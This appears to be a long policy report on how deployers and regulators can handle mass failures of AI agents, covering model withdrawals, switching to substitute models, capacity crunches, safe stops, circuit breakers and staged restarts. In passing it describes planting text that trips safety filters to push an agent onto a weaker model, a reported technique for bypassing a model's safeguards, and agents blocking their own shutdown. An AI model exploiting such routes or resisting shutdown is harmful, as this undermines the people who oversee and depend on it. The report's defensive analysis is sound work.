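Finding every place where the airline uses the model is harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends that companies check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings. A program may be set to use whichever model is newest, or another vendor's product may call the model without the airline's knowledge. The fallback setting may itself point to a withdrawn model.

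Some switches happen while the main model is running normally. When Fable 5's safety filters block a request, Anthropic can rerun it on an Opus model. Anthropic's own apps do this automatically, but developers using its programming interface must set it up. The filters examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block. In principle, an attacker could plant such text to push an agent onto a weaker model.

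Next, the airline has to transfer the record of what the agent has done, what it was about to do and the information it holds about each passenger. If this record exists only in the first model's conversation, it may not transfer. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the company's interface rejects conversations if the blocks that hold the model's reasoning have been edited, reordered or partly removed. A plain task log kept outside the model avoids this problem because any substitute model, or a clerk, can read it.

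Privacy terms can also block a switch to another model. Customers using Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot had to let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, while other Claude models in Copilot ran with no retention. GitHub therefore kept Fable 5 off for business customers until an administrator accepted the terms. An airline with such a model as its fallback would find it unavailable unless someone had already accepted the terms.

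The substitute also needs permission to change bookings. Permanent logins would give an idle system live access, which is attractive to thieves, but issuing logins during the emergency may take hours. A reasonable compromise is a separate service that does not depend on the failed supplier and issues one-hour logins with lower spending limits than the first agent had.

Engineers then need to adapt the agent's prompts and tools, because they tuned its instructions to one model's behaviour. Another model may respond differently to the same instruction, call tools in another format or accept less text at a time. A date written in the wrong order can lead the agent to book the wrong flight. Anthropic publishes a migration guide even for moves between its own models, so moving to another company's model is unlikely to be simpler. The airline should keep a tested set of instructions for the substitute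 and update it whenever the main set changes.

Before the substitute handles real passengers, it should complete some test cases with known answers. These must be as long as the real work, because a short test can mislead. Anthropic describes Fable 5's lead over its other models as largest on long and complex tasks. If the main model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and the substitute 98%, the main model completes a ten-step task without error 95% of the time and the substitute 82%. On a 100-step task, the figures are 61% and 13%. The airline could shorten the substitute's tasks by giving it one passenger at a time and checking its work after each.

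Switching also involves legal checks. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider customer commitments, data restrictions, validation procedures and industry rules before they reroute work. Few companies could do that properly in a few hours, so they need to get most approvals in advance.

The first agent may have cancelled passenger 181's old seat without confirming a new one, or confirmed the new one without recording it. The substitute has to find out which before it acts, or it may book a second seat. It should check the reservation system rather than the first agent's log, which can be wrong about that agent's last action. If every booking request carries a unique number, the reservation system can also recognise and ignore a repeat. Some actions, such as emailing a request to a small hotel, leave nothing that software can look up, so a person has to telephone.

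Returning to the main model is also a switch. Cosmic left its agents on Opus 4.8 until someone moved them back by hand. This was sensible because Fable 5 came back with a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Deployers that had approved the model in early June needed to test it again.

### When everyone chooses the same second supplier

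A deployer can complete every step and still find that the second supplier has no capacity to spare. Computing for AI is expensive, so suppliers have good reason to keep little of it idle. They may have enough for one new customer but far too little for thousands arriving in the same hour.

In June, Anthropic handled 32% of the tokens (short pieces of text) that passed through Vercel's gateway, Google 24%, the Chinese developer DeepSeek 23% and OpenAI 10%, according to Vercel. As a rough illustration, suppose that all of Anthropic's models fail and that every other supplier can handle 20% more than its usual load (an invented figure).

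| Where the displaced work goes | Spare capacity, as a share of all tokens | Displaced work that gets served |
|---|---|---|
| All to OpenAI | 2% | 6% |
| All to Google | 5% | 15% |
| Half to each | 7% | 21% |
| Spread over all other suppliers in proportion to their spare capacity | 14% | About 42% |

The other suppliers would need to handle 47% more work than usual to take all of the work. But if only a fifth of that work is urgent, their combined spare capacity is about twice what the urgent work requires. Google alone could serve three-quarters of the urgent work, and OpenAI alone could serve a third. Spreading deployers across suppliers and serving urgent work first would therefore help a lot, even without new computing capacity.

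The real position could be worse. Tokens are a crude measure because some models need far more computing per token, and Anthropic received 61% of spending on the gateway for 32% of tokens, which suggests heavier work. One gateway's customers may also differ from the market as a whole. However, a supplier that withdraws one model and keeps running its others can eventually use the withdrawn model's machines for the substitute.

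Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether customers leaving Fable 5 overloaded Opus 4.8. IsDown's log shows elevated errors on Opus 4.8 a little over an hour after the suspension notice, but it also lists six incident reports naming that model between 29 May and 8 June, before the withdrawal. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records that about 10% of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed for a little over half an hour on 16 June. Opus 4.8 requests kept failing at that rate for another 80 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Several models failed together again on 23 June, and The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) found no published root cause.

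At an error rate of 10%, an agent that makes 50 calls to a model would finish without a failed call only about once in 200 attempts. Retrying helps if the next call is likely to succeed, but when the errors are caused by overload, thousands of agents retrying at once make the overload worse.

A regulator that collects fallback plans can count how many deployers have named the same second supplier, which no deployer can see. If banks that handle 30% of a country's payments all name one supplier, the regulator could ask for proof that the supplier has enough capacity to serve them all, or ask some of the banks to choose another.

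### Exit plans and retirement notice

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must document, test and regularly review these plans, identify alternatives, and work out how to move the service and its data. Their contracts must also require the old supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period while the firm switches.

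The transition period is useful when a firm leaves because of poor service or a dispute over price. It would not have helped on 12 June, because a contract cannot require a supplier to break the law. Regulators that apply the idea to AI agents should therefore ask for two plans, one that assumes months of notice and one that assumes none. The second is much more demanding and could be limited to tasks that cannot be delayed.

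An exit plan that is never used goes out of date quickly. A simple remedy is to send a few per cent of ordinary work to the substitute every day, so that its logins, instructions and tools stay in use and staff notice when something breaks. The deployer has to maintain two sets of instructions, and a few customers may get slightly worse service. For an agent that does important work, the remedy seems worth these drawbacks.

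Common interfaces make switching easier. A gateway such as Vercel's lets a program reach many developers' models through one connection, so changing supplier can require little more than changing the model's name. The gateway handles differences in message format, but the new model may still behave differently, and the gateway is one more component that can fail. Regulators would gain more by requiring suppliers to let customers export their instructions, tool definitions and task records in a documented format. A mandatory standard for everything else could hold back useful features that only one supplier offers.

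Developers also retire old models, often to free hardware for newer ones. A minimum notice period would give customers time to plan the switch. Six months might suit models behind critical services, since a bank, for example, has to retest its agents and obtain approvals. A few weeks is probably enough for a restaurant's booking agent. These lengths are guesses, and a long period forces the developer to keep running a model that may have known weaknesses. Notice should also cover major changes to a model that keeps its name, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

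### Reserved computing and standby models

A deployer can pay a second supplier to reserve computing capacity for it. If the deployer spends $100,000 a month on its main model and the second supplier charges the same rates, reserving enough for the most urgent fifth of its work adds $20,000 a month, and reserving enough for all of it doubles the bill. The supplier can charge less if it is allowed to use the reserved machines for jobs that can stop at short notice, such as training runs.

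A contract for reserved capacity has to specify what it covers. Anthropic's Priority Tier commitment, for example, is valid for Fable 5 but not for Mythos 5 or the newer Opus 5, so a customer's reservation may not cover the substitute model. A supplier can also sell one reserve to several deployers. As with shared pools of staff, a sizing rule should give those deployers full credit for the reserve only if their main suppliers differ.

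An open-weight model on separate hardware is the strongest protection against a supplier's withdrawal, because no supplier can switch off a copy the deployer holds. Many users of open-weight models lack this protection. Vercel found that such models handled 29% of tokens in June, but that figure includes tokens handled by services that the models' developers run and can withdraw.

The cost of standby servers is manageable for a short list of tasks. If those tasks need two servers that each rent for $20 an hour, keeping both on all year costs about $350,000. If the main model is unavailable once in five years for 19 days, as in June, the deployer pays about $92,000 for each day the servers are needed. That is too much for restaurant bookings but cheap for a hospital or a payment company. Giving the servers routine work while they are on standby would recover part of the cost.

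It is debatable how much worse the standby model performs. Reiners calls Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen comparable to American ones and much cheaper to run. But Vercel's customers gave Anthropic at least 72% of their spending on coding agents and other work where mistakes have serious consequences, so the buyers with most at stake apparently see a difference in performance. A weaker model may be good enough for a limited set of urgent tasks if the deployer has tested it on those tasks.

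GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, became available through Vercel four days after the withdrawal. Its daily use grew roughly fiftyfold by the end of June. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders believe the order disarmed defenders while GLM 5.2 filled the gap. The growth fits that view but does not prove it, because use of a cheap new model can grow as fast from almost nothing without a ban.

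The main drawback of running your own model is security, because you have to supply the filters, monitoring and patches that a commercial supplier would otherwise provide. Small organisations would probably do better to buy the service from a local company that holds its own copy of the weights.

The legal protection is strong but incomplete. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, though export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that US court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate these models. But governments can give orders to users, as the United States did to its own agencies in February. A European hospital that keeps a Chinese model as protection against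 American orders may later face objections to that model from its own government.

### Orders that leave time to switch

Governments can reduce the damage by building a continuity period into an order. New customers would lose the model immediately, while existing deployers with urgent tasks could keep it for some days under conditions such as extra monitoring. Selective access is feasible, since the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before the controls ended. It could have approved such a list in advance and applied it on the first evening.

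If a model is giving attackers real help, however, every extra day exposes more victims, and some of the attackers may have accounts with exempt deployers. The length of the period should therefore depend on the danger. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, is drafting a scale for techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It would score each technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to use and to find. A government could allow two weeks for a low score and none for the highest. The government should do the scoring itself, since the companies drafting the scale sell the models.

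A government can also order a narrower restriction than withdrawing a model. The government's concern in June was hacking, and Anthropic eventually addressed it with a filter for one technique. An order to block all cybersecurity requests until that filter was ready would have stopped some legitimate security work but left most other agents running. An order about foreign nationals need not cut off everyone if suppliers can verify their users' nationality. Regulators could ask suppliers to offer verified accounts to deployers with critical tasks. Those deployers would have to collect and protect their employees' nationality records, and some would have to take foreign staff off the affected work.

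## Stopping and restarting many agents safely

If no person or substitute model can take over an agent's work, the remaining option is to stop the agent and limit the harm. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis in Wuhan, China, stopped in moving traffic.

### The Wuhan stoppage

The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police received the first reports of blocked roads at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic police officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. Some had stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026). The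 doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Nobody was injured, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the cars from behind.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stuck on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. His usual 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, according to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after about half an hour he received an automated message in the car giving a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. Another passenger's screen showed that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger then pressed the SOS button, reached an employee within seconds and got out.

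Early the next morning, police said a suspected system failure had caused the stoppage. City transport officials promised on 2 April to publish the findings of an investigation, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). But neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), and Baidu still had not done so in early September.

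Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thinks the cars probably lost contact with Baidu's central systems, and that a driving software fault is less likely. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary, treats this as established and adds that the lost connection triggered each car's "minimal risk strategy", stopping on the spot. No official has confirmed this explanation, but it fits the "network issue" message and would mean that every car stopped as designed.

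### China's response

In late April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles, which normally need no human to intervene (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). Under the reported suspension, companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to another city. Three national agencies also told cities with robotaxis to review their own safety. Bloomberg cited anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*).

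The licensing freeze also applied to Baidu's competitors, whose cars had kept running. This was a reasonable precaution if their cars would also stop in a traffic lane after losing contact, which a review could check. Licensing resumed gradually after an industry-wide review ended in late June. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports that in October the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou.

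Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts. Its updated terms list network failures, power failures and hacking among the risks that passengers accept when they order a car, but such terms don't help move a stopped car out of a lane.

China's first mandatory safety standard for highly automated cars, which takes effect on 1 July 2027 according to TechNode, addresses this problem. In *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (唐, 2026), Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, says a level 4 car's emergency stop is meant to bring it to a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. The commentary on the outage describes a June draft that required cars to cope on their own when communication or remote assistance fails.

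The outage may have influenced that draft, but the idea for the rule on where to stop is older. Six weeks before the outage, the industry ministry had proposed a similar rule for cars that rely on a human driver as backup, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

Shanghai has gone further for driverless cars in tests and demonstrations. Companies there must send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes and have one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars if the city approves. These details come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide that its author compiled with the help of language models and describes as not authoritative.

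### Why a hundred safe stops can be dangerous

When a single driverless car stops in a lane with its warning lights on, other drivers can go around it until a recovery crew arrives. Stopping is probably safer than letting a faulty car drive on. But when a hundred cars stop together, they may block the road, and there may be no crew free to recover them.

Suppose a company has ten crews, and each needs 30 minutes to reach a stopped car and move it. Clearing 100 cars would take them five hours, even if traffic did not delay them. A company that easily meets Shanghai's 15-minute limit on an ordinary day could miss it for most of its cars in a mass stoppage.

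The danger also grows faster than the number of cars. Two cars that stop side by side block a two-lane road. If ten cars stop at random among 1,000 stretches of such road, two will rarely be on the same stretch, but if 100 cars stop, about five pairs will be.

Agents that only handle information can cause the same kind of trouble. One trading agent that stops buying has little effect on a market, but if hundreds stop together, sellers may find no buyers. To judge whether a stop is safe, deployers should therefore consider what would happen if the largest group of agents that one event could disable stopped all at once.

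### What a safe state must specify

AVSC (2023), an industry group's guidance on automated vehicles, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the safe state a vehicle should reach when it meets circumstances beyond its design. A regulator could require each deployer to describe the safe state of its agents in similar detail. The table gives two examples.

| What to specify | Robotaxi | Payments agent |
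|---|---|---|
| Where to stop | Off the carriageway, in a place the car can reach with its own sensors and stored map | Between two payments |
| Which actions to finish | Clearing a junction, bridge or level crossing | Recording any payment already sent |
| Whom to notify | Passengers, the company and traffic police | Staff, the bank and anyone expecting an urgent payment |
| How long the state can last without a network | Until the battery runs low or passengers need to leave | Until the next wage or tax deadline |
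| How many agents can enter it at once | As many as the kerbs and crews can handle | As many as staff can check before the deadline |

What an agent should finish before it stops depends on why it is being stopped. A self-driving car that has lost its connection can drive to the kerb if its own software still works. An agent that may be obeying an attacker should not finish anything, so a simple program or a person has to complete its urgent actions. Deployers therefore need one procedure for lost contact and another for suspected misbehaviour.

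For the fourth row, deployers can give agents permissions that expire unless a central service renews them, so that an agent nobody can reach eventually stops. Choosing how long the permissions last is difficult. If they last one minute, a two-minute network fault stops every agent. If they last an hour, an agent that goes wrong while out of contact can do damage for up to an hour. A sensible compromise is to let permission for large or irreversible actions expire quickly and permission for routine ones later.

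The expiry times can also vary between agents. If 100 cars lost contact and each stopped at a random time between 5 and 65 minutes later, fewer than two a minute would stop on average. Many passengers on 20-minute trips would arrive before their car stopped. This works only if the cars drive safely without remote help until they stop.

Notices to affected people must not depend on the failed system. A car can store a recorded message that explains what has happened and whether it is safe to get out. The police need one list of all stopped cars and their locations, since a hundred separate calls would overload their phone lines.

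### Preparing the fallback before acting

Shavit and colleagues propose that an agent should always prepare its fallback procedure before it might need one, like the script that notifies people already invited to a meeting. Suppose an agent is moving 200 hospital appointments to another clinic. Before it changes each appointment, it could save a short note outside its own system with the following information:

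1. The change it is about to make, with the old and new times.
2. How to check whether the change went through.
3. How to complete or undo it, and by when.
4. Whom to call if neither is possible.

If the agent stops after cancelling an old appointment but before booking the new one, a simple program can read the note and restore the old time. If another patient has taken that time, the program passes the case to a clerk.

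The proposal was designed for one agent, and procedures that work well alone can interfere with each other when hundreds run together. For example, 500 scripts might all send patients to the same telephone line, or several might try to book the last free appointment. The deployer should therefore run these procedures from a shared queue, with the most urgent first and a limit on how many run at once.

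A malfunctioning agent may also write a bad note. Deployers can reduce this risk by writing templates for common actions and using ordinary software to check that the agent has filled them in. Notes take time to write and store, so a rule could reasonably require them only for actions that are hard to reverse. Shavit and colleagues ask whether users should be responsible for approving an action only if it comes with a fallback. That would be fairer to a company with trained staff than to someone using an agent at home, who could hardly judge whether the fallback works.

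An agent may have started other agents to help with its task. The white paper recommends that the original user be able to shut these down too, so the note should list them. It also recommends that no agent be able to block its own shutdown. A deployer can support this by cancelling the agent's logins at the bank or booking system, which does not require the agent to cooperate.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

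A fault can spread through thousands of agents before anyone decides to stop them. Shavit and colleagues suggest automatic shutdowns when a risk indicator crosses a threshold. They compare these to stock-market circuit breakers, which halt all trading when prices fall too far. The table compares the US rules with those that China introduced in January 2016. Each percentage is a fall in a broad share index from the previous day's close.

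| Market | First halt | Further halt | Close for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7%, for 15 minutes | 13%, for 15 minutes | 20% |
| China, January 2016 | 5%, for 15 minutes | None | 7% |

(The US rules skip the 15-minute halts from 3:25 pm, shortly before the normal close.)

US trading halted at the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time, trading resumed and the market fell less than 13% that day. This is encouraging but does not prove that the halts calmed traders, since nobody knows how prices would have moved without them.

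China's circuit breakers lasted four trading days. On 4 January, the first day, a 5% fall halted trading. Soon after the market reopened, the fall reached 7%, which ended trading for the day. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening, a minute or two after the first halt ended. The regulator suspended the rules that evening.

Traders who expected a halt had a reason to sell before it began, and their selling made the halt more likely. The regulator acknowledged this "magnet effect" but denied that the breakers were the main cause of the fall. Prices were already dropping, so the episode does not show how large the effect was. The design probably strengthened the effect, because the thresholds for the first halt and for closing the market were only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two US thresholds.

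A halt on AI agents could cause a similar rush. If customers know that a bank's payment agents will stop when withdrawals reach a certain level, they have a reason to withdraw money early. The bank can weaken this incentive by promising that urgent payments will continue during a halt. It can also use triggers that early withdrawals cannot set off, such as the agents' error rate on test cases with known answers.

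### Which signals should trigger a halt

A stock exchange can watch a single public index, but AI agents have no equivalent, so a regulator or supplier would have to combine several imperfect signals, such as a sudden rise in reversed payments or many unrelated agents taking the same unusual action. Shavit and colleagues mention another signal, an influx of new jobs from unknown accounts. Wuhan suggests that losing contact with agents is a poor reason to stop them all, because a harmless network fault can also cut contact.

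An automatic limit on actions per request would catch some runaway agents. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. A limit on orders per customer request could have stopped the software much sooner. But such a limit would not detect a lender's chatbots approving too many loans at their normal speed.

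False alarms are a serious problem because each one causes a mass stoppage. A monitor that checks the agents every minute and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks will halt them by mistake about five times a year. If real emergencies happen once in five years, there will be about 26 false halts for each real one.

Requiring two signals to agree before halting the agents greatly reduces false halts. If the signals are checked every minute, and each is wrong once in 1,000 checks independently of the other, they will cause a false halt about once in two years. But two signals that arrive through the same network can be wrong at the same time, and waiting for both to agree may delay the response to a real emergency.

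Halting agents in stages reduces the harm from mistakes. A weak signal could suspend irreversible actions for 15 minutes while routine work continues. Stronger evidence could stop agents from taking new tasks, and only a confirmed danger would put them all in the safe state.

### Who could order a halt

Shavit and colleagues say that, besides the user, the deployer and the operator of the data centre or chips on which an agent runs could stop it. They suggest that both could bear some responsibility if an agent causes significant ongoing harm that they could have halted. The deployer usually knows best what its agents are doing and what would happen if they stopped. A data centre operator may see only that a customer's programs are running, and learning more could violate the customer's privacy.

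A model supplier can see patterns across many deployers that no single deployer can see. But if the supplier cuts off the model without warning, agents may stop halfway through their actions. It would be safer for the supplier to signal each deployer's software to begin its own safe stop, and to cut off the model only if the software does not respond in time. Regulators could keep the power to order a halt across competing suppliers, which no company has the authority to do.

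The power to halt agents also attracts attackers, since a forged stop signal could halt thousands of them. Sending the signal should therefore require approval from two people using separate logins. Software could also keep the signal from stopping more than a fifth of a service's agents at once unless someone confirms the danger through another channel.

Shavit and colleagues also ask what would prevent people from abusing shutdowns to police harmless uses of agents. For example, a government might stop the agents of a newspaper it dislikes, or a supplier might stop a competitor's. Regulators could publish the permitted reasons in advance and make each order expire after a few hours unless an independent official renews it. A public record of every halt and its reason would help expose misuse, although some details of security incidents would have to be published later.

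### When recovery causes a second failure

Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud service erased the internet address of a widely used database in its Virginia region. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the region did not fully recover until the following afternoon.

According to Amazon, the system that manages its physical servers must regularly renew a "lease" with each one. The system relied on the database, so many leases expired during the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Amazon called this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it. They limited new work and restarted parts of the system to clear the queues.

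AI agents could overload a login service in the same way. Suppose the service can approve 1,000 agents a minute, and 30,000 ask at once. Any agent still waiting after ten minutes gives up and asks again, but the service does not delete the abandoned requests. In the first ten minutes, 10,000 agents get in. The service spends the next 20 minutes on abandoned requests from the other 20,000, and by the time it reaches their second requests, those have expired too. No other agent ever gets in. If only 1,000 agents a minute had asked, all 30,000 would have been working after half an hour.

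Amazon also had a problem with false alarms. Automatic checks tested some new servers before their network settings had arrived, marked them as faulty and removed them from service, then restored them when a later test succeeded. Engineers had to switch off the automatic removal. Amazon later promised to limit how much capacity these checks could remove at once. A similar limit would be a good precaution for automatic halts on agents.

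Power companies plan for restart because most power stations need electricity to start. After a total blackout, operators begin with a few stations that can start alone, such as hydroelectric plants with their own small generators. These supply power to larger stations, and operators reconnect customers in blocks so that demand never rises much faster than supply. A common rule of thumb in North America is to add demand equal to no more than about 5% of the running generating capacity at a time. Operators also expect each block to use more power than before the blackout, because heaters and refrigerators switch on at the same time.

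Restarting a power grid is slow even with outside help. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, Spain's grid operator could draw power from France and Morocco but still needed more than 15 hours to restore the national transmission network.

### Requirements for a staged return

Before restarting agents, a deployer should restore the systems they need to work safely, including the login service, records and monitoring, and confirm that the original fault is gone. A short precautionary halt can end automatically if nobody finds a problem, but after a real fault a named person should approve the restart.

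The deployer can then restart a small share of its agents and check the results. Suppose a company handles 6,000 cases an hour, and the restart has introduced a fault that spoils one case in 200. The company must check about 600 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one spoiled case. That takes ten hours with 1% of the agents running and two hours with 5%. A company with many urgent cases will want to start with the larger share, and it can have people check more of the results to compensate.

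Every part of the system needs a limit on repeated attempts. If an agent, its gateway and its booking tool each try up to three times, one task can generate 27 requests. A simple solution is to let only one of them retry, with longer and partly random waits between attempts. The deployer can also cap retries at, say, 10% of normal traffic, so that they cannot overwhelm a recovering service. Each request should have an expiry time, after which the service deletes it.

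Before unfinished tasks resume, the deployer has to check which actions already went through, as it would when switching to another model. Unique request numbers prevent most duplicates, but some payment services store the numbers for as little as 24 hours, so they may not detect a repeated request after a longer stoppage.

Unique numbers also fail when a person has done the work in the meantime. A clerk who pays an urgent invoice through the bank's website creates a payment with a different number. The deployer should therefore compare the supplier, amount and invoice number as well, and staff should record what they did by hand in a form the agents can read. Some tasks will no longer make sense, such as booking a seat on a flight that has left, and software should cancel these before the agents restart.

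When a supplier restores a popular model, thousands of deployers may try to return in the same minute, even if each has planned its own restart carefully. The supplier could give each deployer a starting time and serve hospitals and payment systems before restaurant booking services. Regulators could require the supplier to agree on this order in advance, because a supplier that decides during an outage may favour its largest customers.

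## Testing fallbacks against joint failure

A fallback can work every day for years without anyone learning whether it would survive a joint failure. For instance, the lender's 20 clerks could handle the work on every ordinary day but be far too few if all the chatbots stopped at once.

Some fallbacks get no daily use, so their faults stay hidden. In January 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database by mistake, and the company discovered that none of its five backup and replication methods worked reliably. It recovered most of the data only because an engineer happened to have made a copy about six hours earlier. GitLab could have found the problem before the deletion by trying to restore a database from each backup.

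### What counts as passing

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo and the city cited very different figures. Both sets of figures can be right, but they can't settle whether the human fallback was good enough, because nobody had set a standard beforehand. Testing a fallback without a pass mark leads to the same argument over whether it was good enough.

UK banks and insurers must set a standard of this kind, called an impact tolerance, for each of their important services. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises them, defines it as the maximum tolerable disruption to the service. Firms must express it as a length of time and can add other measures, such as the number of interrupted transactions. They set it at the point where further disruption would endanger the firm itself, an insurer's policyholders or, for the most important firms,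 UK financial stability. Since March 2025, firms have had to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios, even when the disruption starts at a supplier.

Several features of the impact tolerance suit joint failures of AI agents. Firms must assume that a disruption has happened, however unlikely it was, so a manager can't dismiss a joint failure as too rare to matter. The tolerance applies at peak times as well as on ordinary days. A service that keeps running but gives unreliable results is outside its tolerance, so the rule covers agents that stay available but act wrongly.

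The main weakness is that each firm chooses its own limit. A board has some reason to choose a long one, and a limit that is reasonable for one firm may be too long for a whole country. A one-day delay in payments at one bank hurts its customers, but shops and employers may run out of cash if 20 banks delay payments on the same day.

The two-hour recovery standard for payment systems and clearing houses is stricter and more uniform. Under international principles from 2012, settlement, the final transfer of money and securities, should also finish by the end of the day. But a fast restart can be dangerous if the data are wrong, since other firms will act on them. Under 2016 guidance on cyber attacks, operators should still aim to recover within two hours, but not resume in a way that increases the danger. The PRA similarly accepts that suspending a service can do less harm than continuing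 it.

A restart time also ignores the queue. In the earlier staffing example, the backlog from a two-hour failure took at least 20 hours to clear. A pass mark for agents should therefore cover how long customers wait and how many results are wrong. For a payments company it might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> If every agent that uses one model fails in the busiest hour of the month, at least 999 in 1,000 protected payments still reach the right account within four hours, and the company can keep this up for three days.

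Firms can also reduce the harm while the service is down. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2022 test of a payments disruption, which showed that measures such as giving customers credit matter, as does finding another way to pay. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee used that test to revise its tolerance for payments, so regulators can change a pass mark as they learn more.

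### A ladder of tests

The PRA lets firms choose between paper assessments, simulations and live-system tests. For AI agents, it is useful to divide these categories further and add an exercise involving many firms.

| Test | What it reveals | What it risks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk exercise, in which staff talk through a failure | Missing plans and unclear authority | False confidence, since nobody does the actual work | A few people for half a day |
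| Simulated failure on copies of the systems | How fast and how accurately the fallback works | Misleading results if the copies differ from the live systems | Copies, realistic cases and some days of preparation |
| Deliberate shutdown of live components | Broken failover and hidden connections | Lost or repeated work for real customers | Engineers on standby |
| Full running on the fallback for a set period | Problems that build up, such as tired staff or usage limits | Worse service for everyone affected | Extra staff or computing for the whole period |
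| Exercise across a sector | Fallbacks that several firms are counting on at once | Leaks about weaknesses | Thousands of working days |

A desk exercise is easy enough to repeat after every major change, and it can include suppliers. In November 2024, financial regulators and cloud companies in the Asia-Pacific region talked through a severe cloud outage, comparing their plans and looking for ways regulators could step in, according to Finextra's *Apac regulators conduct cloud crisis management exercise*. The US fund industry ran a simulation about suppliers with hidden dependencies, which ICI's *Examining Broader Resiliency Challenges Beyond Traditional Cybersecurity Threats* calls fourth-party risk. An AI deployer has this risk if it buys an agent from a company that rents the model from another.

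Netflix made live shutdowns routine with a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to fix any damage. An AI deployer could start by blocking 1% of its agents' calls to the main model for ten minutes and checking that the work moves to the substitute.

Some faults, such as a generator overheating, appear only after hours of use. US hospitals therefore run their emergency generators for four hours at least once every three years, in addition to half an hour each month. A deployer could run its agents on the second model for a whole day, long enough to reach a daily usage limit. A company whose fallback is people can't hand over all the work, since that would take 1,000 staff in the earlier example. It can give the 50 reserve staff the protected tasks for a day while the agents continue with the rest.

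A sector-wide exercise is expensive mainly because it involves so many people. SIFMA, a trade association for the US securities industry, had nearly 1,000 participants from more than 100 institutions in its Quantum Dawn VIII exercise. They had to deal with a hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage at a market operator and a cyber attack at the same time. If each person gave one day, the exercise took about 1,000 working days, not counting preparation. Confident firms are the least likely to test themselves without being asked, and SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* concluded that the sector was confident in its resilience but that some firms needed to understand systemic risks better.

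Regulators could require live tests and full running only for services on the protected list, and accept a desk exercise for others, such as a restaurant's booking agent. The PRA expects firms that change their operations more often to test more often. By that standard, an annual test would not be enough for an agent whose model changes several times a year.

### The Bank of England's simulations and the 2027 test

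In 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected that description in a letter of 1 April (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Bruce reports that the Bank is using scenario analysis and simulations, with a focus on herding, where many AI agents react to bad news by selling at the same time and push prices down further (2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

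One such simulation is Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, launched on 4 June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). Agents based on language models manage portfolios in an artificial market. According to a separate BIS outline, also titled *Project Logos*, the researchers will compare them with agents that follow fixed rules, look for what makes them behave alike, put the market under stress and test interventions. If the AI agents sell together and the rule-based ones don't, the researchers could change the model or the instructions one at a time to find out why. Lopez-Lira built an earlier market of this kind and warned in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) that prompts can produce correlated behaviour.

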